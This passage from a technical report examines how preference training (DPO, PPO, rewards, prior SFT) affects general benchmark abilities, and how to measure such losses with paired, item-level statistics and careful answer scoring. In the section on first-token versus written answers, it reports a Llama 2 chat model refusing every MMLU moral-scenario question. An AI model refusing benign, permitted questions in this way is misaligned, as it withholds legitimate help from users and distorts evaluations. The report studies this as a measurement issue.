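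The DPO loss partly supports the first argument. It depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from the reference, so every pair has the same weight when training begins, even if the model already ranks the two responses correctly. This also weakens the second argument, because DPO rewards a relative shift towards the preferred response and does not require the model to reverse its original ranking.

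In experiments with Llama, positive margins did seem riskier. The team therefore gave them three times the weight of negative ones in a risk score:

$$s=0.25\max(0,-m_{\text{ref}})+0.75\max(0,m_{\text{ref}})$$

A margin of 0.4 gives a risk of 0.3, while a margin of −0.4 gives a risk of 0.1.

The other feature linked to forgetting is the difference in length between the two responses. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, the total rises by 3 for the preferred response and by 1 for the rejected one. The DPO loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. If the responses were the same length, the two increases would cancel out.

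To test these ideas, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each risk score, divided them into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama model on each group. In the table below, "loss" is the fall in the five-test average and "gain" is the rise in preference accuracy, both in percentage points. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

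| Risk group | Loss, sorted by margin | Gain, sorted by margin | Loss, sorted by length difference | Gain, sorted by length difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

The model lost 3.48 points after training on the highest-risk margin group and 0.08 after training on the lowest-risk group. It also learned the least about preferences from the highest-risk group. The starting model, the method and the number of pairs were the same each time, so the difference must come from the data or from chance variation between runs. Pairs with extreme margins could also differ in subject, quality or length, so the margin itself may not be the cause. Length difference had a weaker and less regular effect.

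The third feature, how much a pair's vocabulary resembled that of general test data, had no clear relation to forgetting. However, the group with the most similar vocabulary gained only 1.67 points in preference accuracy, compared with 3.80 points for the group with the least similar.

### How much data the training needs

The team's selection method, BALIGN, adds up each pair's risk scores for all three features and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. The table compares training on these pairs with training on all pairs and on a random 5%.

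| Model | Data | Loss, all pairs | Loss, random 5% | Loss, BALIGN 5% | Gain, all pairs | Gain, random 5% | Gain, BALIGN 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama | Harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen | Helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen | Harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

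Much of the benefit came from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided between half and four-fifths of the loss. With Llama and the harmlessness data, choosing the pairs carefully avoided only another 0.15 points of loss, about as much as one more correct answer on HumanEval would add to the average. Training on 5% of the pairs takes about 50 updates, compared with about 1,000 for all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller loss comes from fewer updates or from fewer distinct examples.

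Careful selection had a larger effect on what the model learned about preferences. On Qwen's harmlessness data, the random sample produced less than half the full set's gain in preference accuracy, while BALIGN's gain was slightly larger than the full set's. Preference accuracy is a limited measure because it shows whether a model can rank two responses, not whether it writes better ones. The team also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same general benchmarks, so its small losses on those benchmarks are weaker evidence that it protects other abilities.

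Kim and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.5, which sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. Varying it had a similar effect to varying the amount of data. Larger values usually preserved more general ability, while smaller ones gave more weight to learning the preferences.

Other evidence suggests that large preference sets may bring little benefit in conversation. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on subsets of UltraFeedback. With DPO and three related methods, scores on MT-Bench, a chat test judged by GPT-4, peaked with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, at most a sixth of the full set. If the same is true of other data, developers could train on fewer examples and avoid some of the loss without giving up much improvement in chat.

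### What the reward favours

The reward can also affect test scores when the prompts and the starting model stay the same. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained copies of one SFT model with PPO, each with a different reward. Two of the rewards came from public reward models, UltraRM-13B and StarlingRM-34B. The others were formulas that the researchers wrote.

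The simplest formula rewards length, at one point per hundred words. The next multiplies this by the share of three-word sequences that are not repeats, so a 200-word response with 90% distinct sequences scores 1.8. Another also multiplies the score by a measure of how closely the response relates to the question. The last formula rewards long, relevant responses to open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, but rewards similarity to a reference answer when the question has a definite answer.

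Kim and Seo measured improvement by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses to those of a fixed comparison model. They measured side effects with Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks that includes deciding whether one text follows from another.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1 | 28.8 |
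| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| Length | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length, no repetition, relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Separate rules for two kinds of question | 37.2 | 34.9 |

StarlingRM-34B produced the highest win rate but halved the SuperNI score. This does not necessarily mean serious damage to language ability, because SuperNI is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer and, like F1, penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "yes", a correct 40-word explanation containing that word scores only about 5 out of 100. Rewarding length alone cut the SuperNI score to 7.4, so longer answers probably account for much of the fall elsewhere in the table too. When Kim and Seo ran similar training on Anthropic's data, the average response grew from 126 tokens to 220 with StarlingRM-34B and to 351 with the length reward.

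The formula with separate rules for the two kinds of question raised the win rate by 14 points and left the SuperNI score unchanged. When the researchers assigned questions to the two kinds at random, the score fell to 28.4, so it matters that the model learns when a short answer is appropriate. But this formula also uses reference answers, which the other rewards do not. This gave the model practice in the kind of answer that scores well on SuperNI, so the unchanged score does not show that the formula protected the model's underlying ability better than the other rewards did.

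### The model before the preference step

Saeidi and colleagues also applied DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO directly to the pretrained model instead of an SFT model. IPO is a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. The table shows MMLU scores for Mistral 7B.

| Preference method | Without SFT first | With SFT first |
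|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.14 | 59.88 |
| KTO | 62.31 | 59.53 |
| IPO | 62.44 | 59.87 |
| CPO | 62.61 | 59.14 |

The SFT model scored 60.92 on MMLU, and the preference training that followed lowered the score by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Meng and colleagues found a drop of 1.6 points after applying DPO to a similar Mistral SFT model. Skipping SFT made a larger difference, raising the final model's score by 2.6 to 3.5 points. But without SFT, the DPO and IPO models did worse than the SFT model in conversation on MT-Bench, while the KTO and CPO models remained comparable to models that had gone through SFT.

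Saeidi and colleagues also trained Mistral's own chat model and tested it on BoolQ, which does supply a passage. The version given more SFT scored 86.0%, and the four preference-trained versions scored between 85.0% and 86.2%. This suggests that preference training harmed the model's ability to answer yes-or-no reading questions no more than the extra SFT did. Both could still have lowered the score, because the comparison doesn't include the chat model as released.

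Experiments with other kinds of reward also suggest that SFT can be the more damaging stage. In a 2026 experiment, SFT lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning hardly lowered them. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, not responses people preferred. The result agrees with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also rewarded correct answers.

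One reason to expect less damage from reinforcement learning is that the model trains on its own responses, which are already fairly probable. This is also true of PPO with a preference reward, but usually not of DPO on stored pairs. Training on its own responses does not guarantee that a model avoids damage, since InstructGPT's PPO model and the OpenLLaMA model trained by rejection sampling both did so and got worse at answering questions about passages. A preference reward can favour long, cautious or elaborate responses, whereas a mathematics reward depends on the final answer being right, so the results for one may not apply to the other.

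### Causes and model sizes

Experiments that vary the amount of preference training provide the broadest evidence of a causal effect. Losses grew with further training in the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, and training on less data reduced them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. These results come from two teams using two quite different methods. Evidence that certain response pairs do more damage comes mainly from one team's work on the same Llama and Qwen models. The evidence on rewards comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters and shows an effect on scores more clearly than an effect on ability.

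The starting model also matters, but the reason is less clear. Llama lost more than three times as much as Qwen when trained on the same harmlessness data with the same settings. The two models differ in pretraining, earlier preference training and design, any of which could explain the gap. Saeidi and colleagues isolated the effect of a prior SFT stage more directly, though only on one 7-billion-parameter model.

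None of these experiments measured lost ability while varying only model size. Kim and Seo compared models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but measured only reward and win rate. The variation between repeated runs is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best model, which is a reasonable way to get a good model but doesn't show how much the results vary.

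Causal evidence is scarcest for reading. Only one of these experiments, on OpenLLaMA, tracked written answers to questions about a passage as preference training progressed. That model has 3 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger models, especially since Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the scores of small models but not large ones.

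## Comparing answers question by question

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Most of the evidence so far consists of differences between averages. Researchers who save a model's answers from before and after training can also compare them question by question and count how many went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

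### Four outcomes for an item

Each item has four possible outcomes. The model can be right both times, wrong both times, right before training and wrong after it, or wrong before and right after. Researchers call the share of items that go from right to wrong forgetting, and the share that go from wrong to right backward transfer. If a benchmark has $N$ items, of which the model loses $L$ and gains $G$, then

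$$F=\frac{L}{N},\qquad BT=\frac{G}{N},\qquad \Delta=BT-F$$

where $\Delta$ is the ordinary change in the score. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right before preference training. Afterwards it gets 80 of those wrong, but it gets 70 others right.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

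The score falls by 1.0 point, from 70.0% to 69.0%, but 15% of the answers have changed.

How much this matters depends on the test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that facts are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The argument is weaker for reading tests, where each passage is only a sample of the many that users might supply. A model that starts misreading 80 passages but newly understands 70 others reads about as well as before, so the average is a fair summary. The questions it newly gets wrong are still worth inspecting, because they may have something in common. For example, if most of them can't be answered from the passage, the model has become worse at noticing missing information.

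### The standard error of a paired difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Another sample would have given a somewhat different change in score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. To calculate it, researchers give each item a value $d_i$ of −1 if the model lost it, +1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. Then

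$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{N}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{F+BT-(BT-F)^2}{N}}$$

In the example, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.15-0.0001)/1000}$, or about 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

A reader who has only the two averages must treat them as independent:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{N}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N}}$$

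With $p_0=0.70$ and $p_1=0.69$, this gives about 2.1 points. The unpaired figure is larger because it includes variation in how hard the sampled questions are. A hard sample lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of that variation. An unpaired comparison would need about 2.8 times as many questions to be as precise as a paired one.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that items the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't show which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that changed. If training were equally likely to make the model lose or gain an item, each of the 150 changed items would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 70 would occur about 46% of the time. A model that lost 12 items and gained 2 would also have fallen by 1.0 point, but chance would produce a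 split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time, so the same fall would be much stronger evidence of harm.

Reading tests need a further adjustment because they usually have several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions on one passage give less information than ten questions on ten passages. DROP has roughly 9,600 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on the high school part of RACE.

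Those figures are for single scores, and the effect on a paired difference could be smaller. But they are a reason for caution about the three points that the larger Tülu 3 model lost on DROP after DPO. If each of its two scores had a standard error of 1.34, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, and a three-point fall could easily be chance. A paired comparison might show whether it was.

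### How large a loss a test can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a simple formula for the smallest change that meets this standard:

$$\delta^*\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of answers that change in either direction. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false alarm rate, and 0.84, for the power. With 1,000 items and 15% of answers changing, the smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.4 points. Detecting a one-point loss would take about 11,800 items.

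The table below applies the formula to some common benchmarks. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items | Value of one item | Detectable loss, 5% change | Detectable loss, 15% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 104 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

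A smaller loss may still show up, but a test of that size would miss it more than 20% of the time.

On the Winograd set, even a very large change can be ambiguous. With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT's SFT model got 81 of the 104 items right and the PPO model got 68, a fall of 12.5 points but only 13 items. That fall is unlikely to be due to chance if about 20 answers changed between the models, but could plausibly be if 45 did. OpenAI published only the scores, so we can't tell how many changed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also shows that the usual standard-error formulas tend to understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. An exact coin-toss calculation on the changed items is safer for a set this small.

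Low power is common in published comparisons too. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) used individual answers to compare each pair of five open models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K, making 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Without pairing, the comparisons would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

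Many of the changes in the tables for SimPO and related methods are also smaller than two points. A model's versions before and after preference training probably agree on more answers than Kotawala's five models did, so comparing them should have somewhat more statistical power. But researchers can use that advantage only if they keep the individual answers.

### Showing that a loss is small

Finding no significant loss does not show that training did no harm, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes inferring no effect from a non-significant result as a common mistake. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. They compared four models before and after compression on four benchmarks, using 500 questions from each, and no score changed by more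 than 3.2 points. But if 10% of the answers had changed, the test could have reliably detected only differences of about 4.0 points or more. The results could therefore mean that compression did no harm or that it lowered scores by a point or two. The team had not kept the individual answers, so it could not check how many had changed.

Showing that a loss is small takes a different kind of test. As *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers test the whole population. They can, however, decide what difference would be too small to matter and test whether the true difference is smaller than that. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) sets out the steps:

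1. Before running the test, choose a margin $m$, the largest difference that would still count as "the same".
2. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Claim equivalence if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$.
4. If only losses matter, claim non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above $-m$.

A non-inferiority test suits a check for side effects because an improvement in reading isn't a problem. Suppose the margin is two points. In the example with 1,000 items, the interval reaches down to −3.4, so the team can't conclude that any loss is smaller than two points, even though it found no significant loss. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.8 to −0.2. The team could then conclude that training lowered the score, but by less than two points.

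*NOLLI* (2026) reports a result of this kind for puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests found a difference between the two languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for measuring an alignment tax, because most reported losses would fall within it.

A margin calculated from the results is weaker evidence of equivalence than one set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) presents such margins only as bounds on how large an effect could be, and does not claim that the two conditions are equivalent.

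A margin on the average score also does little to limit forgetting. In the example with 10,000 items, the score stays within the two-point margin even though the model now gets 800 items wrong that it used to get right. Where particular facts matter, a team could set a separate limit on forgetting.

### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues made the broadest item-by-item comparison of models before and after further training. They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, divided into nine groups by subject. The training included extra pretraining on code or mathematics, instruction tuning and training in long reasoning. Forgetting ranged from 1.3% of items for one reasoning model to 28.8% for a model trained heavily on mathematics.

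Of these, instruction tuning is the closest to this report's subject because it turns a pretrained model into a chat model. The table gives results for three of the nine models in that part of the study. "Lost" is forgetting and "gained" is backward transfer, both as percentages of items after correcting for guessing.

| Group | Qwen2.5 7B lost | Qwen2.5 7B gained | Qwen2.5 32B lost | Qwen2.5 32B gained | Llama 3.1 8B lost | Llama 3.1 8B gained |
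|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 17.5 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
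| Mathematics | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| All | 8.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting as low to moderate overall. The nine models lost between 6.7% and 13.0% of items in total, and larger models in the same family generally lost less. Losses were worst in culture and knowledge, while mathematics had the largest gains, from 14% to 22% of items. The language group includes HellaSwag and questions about sarcasm and ambiguous pronouns. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 9.2% of the items in this group and gained 8.3%, so its average score there would have changed little.

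A model can lose only items it could already answer, so the starting level affects these figures. The Llama model lost 25.3% of the culture items but only 7.3% of the mathematics items. By the team's estimate, it could initially answer 79.1% of the culture items and 30.5% of the mathematics items. It therefore lost about a third of the culture items it could answer and a quarter of the mathematics items, a much smaller contrast than between the raw percentages.

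The group names are also broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BigBench-Hard, one about sport and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two miscellaneous MMLU subjects with a counting task and MCTest, a set of reading questions about short stories. Because MCTest is in the knowledge group, the published figures don't show how reading changed. The team also grouped tests that showed similar patterns of loss and gain, which makes the groups look more distinct than they would if the tests had been grouped without regard to the results.

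Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from differences in the prompts. The pretrained models were given worked examples and, on MMLU, answered without writing out their reasoning, while the chat models reasoned step by step. Most of the mathematics questions come from MMLU, where written reasoning helps considerably. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to chat models making better use of what they already know, and they caution that a model that stops answering a question correctly may still have the knowledge to answer it.

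### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test will get some items right the first time and wrong the second, even if it has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues try to subtract these cases. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. Wrong answers then make up $(k-1)/k$ of all guesses, and lucky ones make up $1/k$. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of items it gets right by luck is

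$$x=\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

At 80% accuracy with four options, $x$ is $0.20/3$, or 6.7%, so the model really knows 73.3% of the items. The team then estimates the forgetting due to chance by multiplying the lucky share before training by the overall error rate afterwards:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

They subtract this from the raw forgetting and replace any negative result with zero. In their example, accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, and raw forgetting is 10%. They say the corrected forgetting is only about 6%, but their formula gives 8%, because the chance term is $0.067\times0.30=0.02$.

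The formula also seems to subtract too little. It applies the overall error rate of 30% to the items the model had guessed correctly. The model did not know those items, and if it still doesn't, it will guess again and be wrong three times in four. Chance then explains $0.067\times0.75=0.05$, or 5 points, which leaves only 5 points as real forgetting. The formula's figure of 2 points would be right if the model had since learned 60% of those items, the same share as it now knows of the whole test.

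Applying the formula to a model that has not changed makes the problem clearer. Let $\kappa$ be the share of items the model knows, and suppose it takes the same test twice, guessing afresh on the rest. The share of items that go from right to wrong is

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{k-1}{k^2}$$

while the formula subtracts

$$(1-\kappa)^2\,\frac{k-1}{k^2}$$

The formula's correction matches the share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance only if the model guesses on every question or on none. A model that can answer 60% of a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. Between the two runs, 7.5% of its answers would go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 3 percentage points, so the other 4.5 are counted as forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing.

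This suggests that the corrected figures overstate both forgetting and backward transfer. The difference between the two is more reliable, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each. The correction is still best treated as a rough adjustment, because real models don't guess at random. They can often rule out an option, and they may consistently prefer the same wrong answer, in which case chance would change fewer answers than either calculation assumes.

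### Reruns of the same model

Answers can also change because of random sampling. Harmon and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. If a model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly on any run, the item will go from right to wrong in 16% of pairs of runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Researchers can measure prediction noise directly by running the same model again with a different random seed. In a forgetting study, they would test the starting checkpoint twice and count how many answers changed without any training.

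Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in the study, comes close to such a control because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its extra reinforcement learning barely changed it. It lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%, which suggests that prediction noise was small for this model after the correction for guessing. Smaller models with less confident predictions would probably vary more. The reported standard deviations, mostly below one point for total forgetting, don't show how large the noise was, because every run could have a similar number of chance losses on different items.

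Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In a hypothetical test of 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeated answers also help define forgetting better, since a fall from nine correct answers in ten to two in ten is much stronger evidence than a single change from right to wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to remove noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

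The larger problem for studying preference training is that Harmon and colleagues compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so the losses could come from SFT or from the preference step. Comparing the SFT and DPO models that Ai2 released for Tülu 3 in the same way would separate the two effects.

### Losses among initially correct answers

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, divide the number of lost items by the number the model originally got right, not by the number on the whole test. In the example with 1,000 items, forgetting is then 80 out of 700, or 11.4%, instead of 8%. The remaining 88.6% is called retention. This denominator makes it easier to compare tests on which a model started at different levels.

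The team studied supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and a set of arithmetic problems. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the average score rose by 0.05 points. Three of the four tests used likelihood scoring, which involves no random sampling, so prediction noise cannot explain the changes there.

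In another experiment, they used different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, to train the 1.7-billion-parameter version to judge the stance of Chinese texts. Each row shows the average of two training runs over the same four tests.

| Learning rate | Change in average score (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | −0.1 | 97.0 |
| 0.0000003 | −0.7 | 94.7 |
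| 0.000001 | −2.0 | 89.6 |
| 0.000003 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.00001 | −28.0 | 32.9 |

At a learning rate of 0.000003, the average score fell by only three points, but the model gave wrong answers to almost 18% of the questions it had originally got right. None of the four tests includes questions about a passage. The team did test a 4-billion-parameter model on BoolQ after similar training, and its score fell from 85.1% to 79.0%, but they report only the average scores.

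Cho and colleagues do not correct for guessing, which can make retention look very low when a model had little understanding to begin with. In a small trial, a model's WinoGrande score fell from 54.3% to 51.4%, and it kept only 49% of its initially correct answers. WinoGrande has two options per item, so random guessing would keep about half. Most of the answers the model lost were probably lucky guesses in the first place.

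## Lost ability or a changed way of answering

If a model answers questions incorrectly after preference training that it answered correctly before, it may no longer be able to work out the answers, or it may give them in a form that the test does not credit. Counting these questions does not show which explanation is right, so researchers can keep the model fixed and change the test. If a different prompt or scoring rule restores the score, the model still had the ability.

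### How preference training disturbs scoring

Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of responses. Bai and colleagues warn that this can make rigidly formatted tests unreliable, because every response the test accepts may have become improbable. They encountered this problem in a gender bias test that used openings such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than plain ones to continue with a gendered term such as "father", so the test compared tiny probabilities and mostly measured noise. When the team put the gendered term before the occupation and added a "For work" clause, the RLHF models' biases closely tracked those of the plain models.

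Multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the letters A to D have the same weakness. Suppose the four letters together have 90% of the next-token probability before preference training but only 2% afterwards, because the model now begins most responses with "Sure" or a restatement of the question. The software still records the most probable letter as the answer, although the model would rarely begin a response with any of the four. A shift of half a percentage point could change the recorded answer, even if the full response still ended with the right option.

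A conversational opening can spoil a first-token score even when the written answer is correct. Scoring the written answer avoids this problem but has others. Longer responses lower F1, and hedging can leave no single option for a program to extract. A refusal leaves no written answer to score, though first-token scoring can still compare the probabilities of the answer letters.

### First tokens and written answers

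In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods give different answers for the same model and question. They tested six chat models from Meta and Mistral. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability as the first token. Then they let the model write its response and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. They repeated each question ten times with the options in a different order. The table gives their MMLU results as percentages. For these results, the prompt told the models to give only a single letter.

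| Chat model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two methods gave different answers to more than half of the questions. First-token scoring put the model's accuracy 6.1 points lower than the other method did, a larger gap than most of the MMLU losses reported after preference training. A team that used only first-token scoring on this model could mistake such a gap for lost knowledge.

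The methods can give similar accuracy and still disagree on individual items. Mixtral's two scores differ by 0.4 points, but 9.0% of its answers differ. A researcher who scored the starting checkpoint by first tokens and the trained model by its written answers would therefore count many items as lost or gained even if training had changed nothing.

The team also used 414 survey questions about public issues, on which the mismatch for the Llama 2 models fell from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but many mismatches had nothing to do with safety. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't remove it. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject, while first-token scoring recorded a letter for each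 question.

Wang and colleagues found the largest mismatches in models with heavy training on conversation or safety, which fits the idea that preference training is partly responsible. But they tested only finished chat models, so they could not tell how much of the mismatch existed before preference training.

Written answers also seem more stable than first-token answers. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up that altered the questions and prompts, found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its text. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust. In the survey test, five of the six models changed their written answers less than their first-token answers when the options were reordered. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that refuses every time counts as perfectly consistent.

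### The same model under different prompts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt and the scoring rule for eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the 5,700 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues had checked for errors. One scoring rule searched the response for text patterns such as "The answer is". Another used xFinder, a language model trained to extract the chosen option. The table shows average percentages for the eight models.

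| Prompt | Accuracy, text patterns | Responses with no pattern found | Accuracy, xFinder | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8 | 5.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Request to reason first | 57.6 | 8.2 | 60.3 | Not applicable |
| Required answer format | 57.7 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| Five worked examples | 60.3 | 0.8 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

When text patterns are used to extract the answers, the models seem to gain nothing from reasoning before they answer. They score 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a required format. Reasoning raises the score by 2.3 points when xFinder is used instead. The patterns hid this improvement because they found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses. A preference-trained model that had started to explain its answers could look worse, or no better, for the same reason.

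Worked examples raised accuracy over the plain prompt by 2.5 points when text patterns extracted the answers, but by only 1.0 point when xFinder did. More than half of their apparent benefit therefore came from making answers easier to extract. On OpenBookQA, the examples added 3.5 points with xFinder, so they can also improve the answers themselves.

Even xFinder missed some answers that people could identify. Four annotators read a total of 1,000 responses and recorded the intended answer to each. Molfese and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. For responses with reasoning, text patterns scored 84.3 against the annotators' answers and the better version of xFinder scored 90.3, while the annotators scored 97.0 against one another. First-token answers scored only 74.7 with the plain prompt, but their average accuracy was within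 1.4 points of xFinder's, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out in the average.

A change of prompt can also have a larger effect than a round of training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Extra RLHF lowered the score to 46.8%, but adding "Let's think step by step" to the original model's prompt lowered its score more, to 44.7%. When the team instead generated ten lines of reasoning from the original model and kept the most confident answer, the score rose to 58.5%. They tested the RLHF version only with the standard prompt, so it is unclear how much of its 6.9-point loss would remain with a better prompt. The added sentence made almost no difference to a smaller Gemma model, so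 the effect of a prompt can vary between models.

There is less evidence on the chat template. Harmon and colleagues used a chat template without worked examples on models with extra pretraining on code. Such a model might answer a question about a US president and then go on writing code, sometimes with the answer embedded in it. Worked examples reduced the problem. This is a failure to stop or to follow the format, and it is weak evidence of whether the model knows the president's name.

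### Which task the prompt suggests

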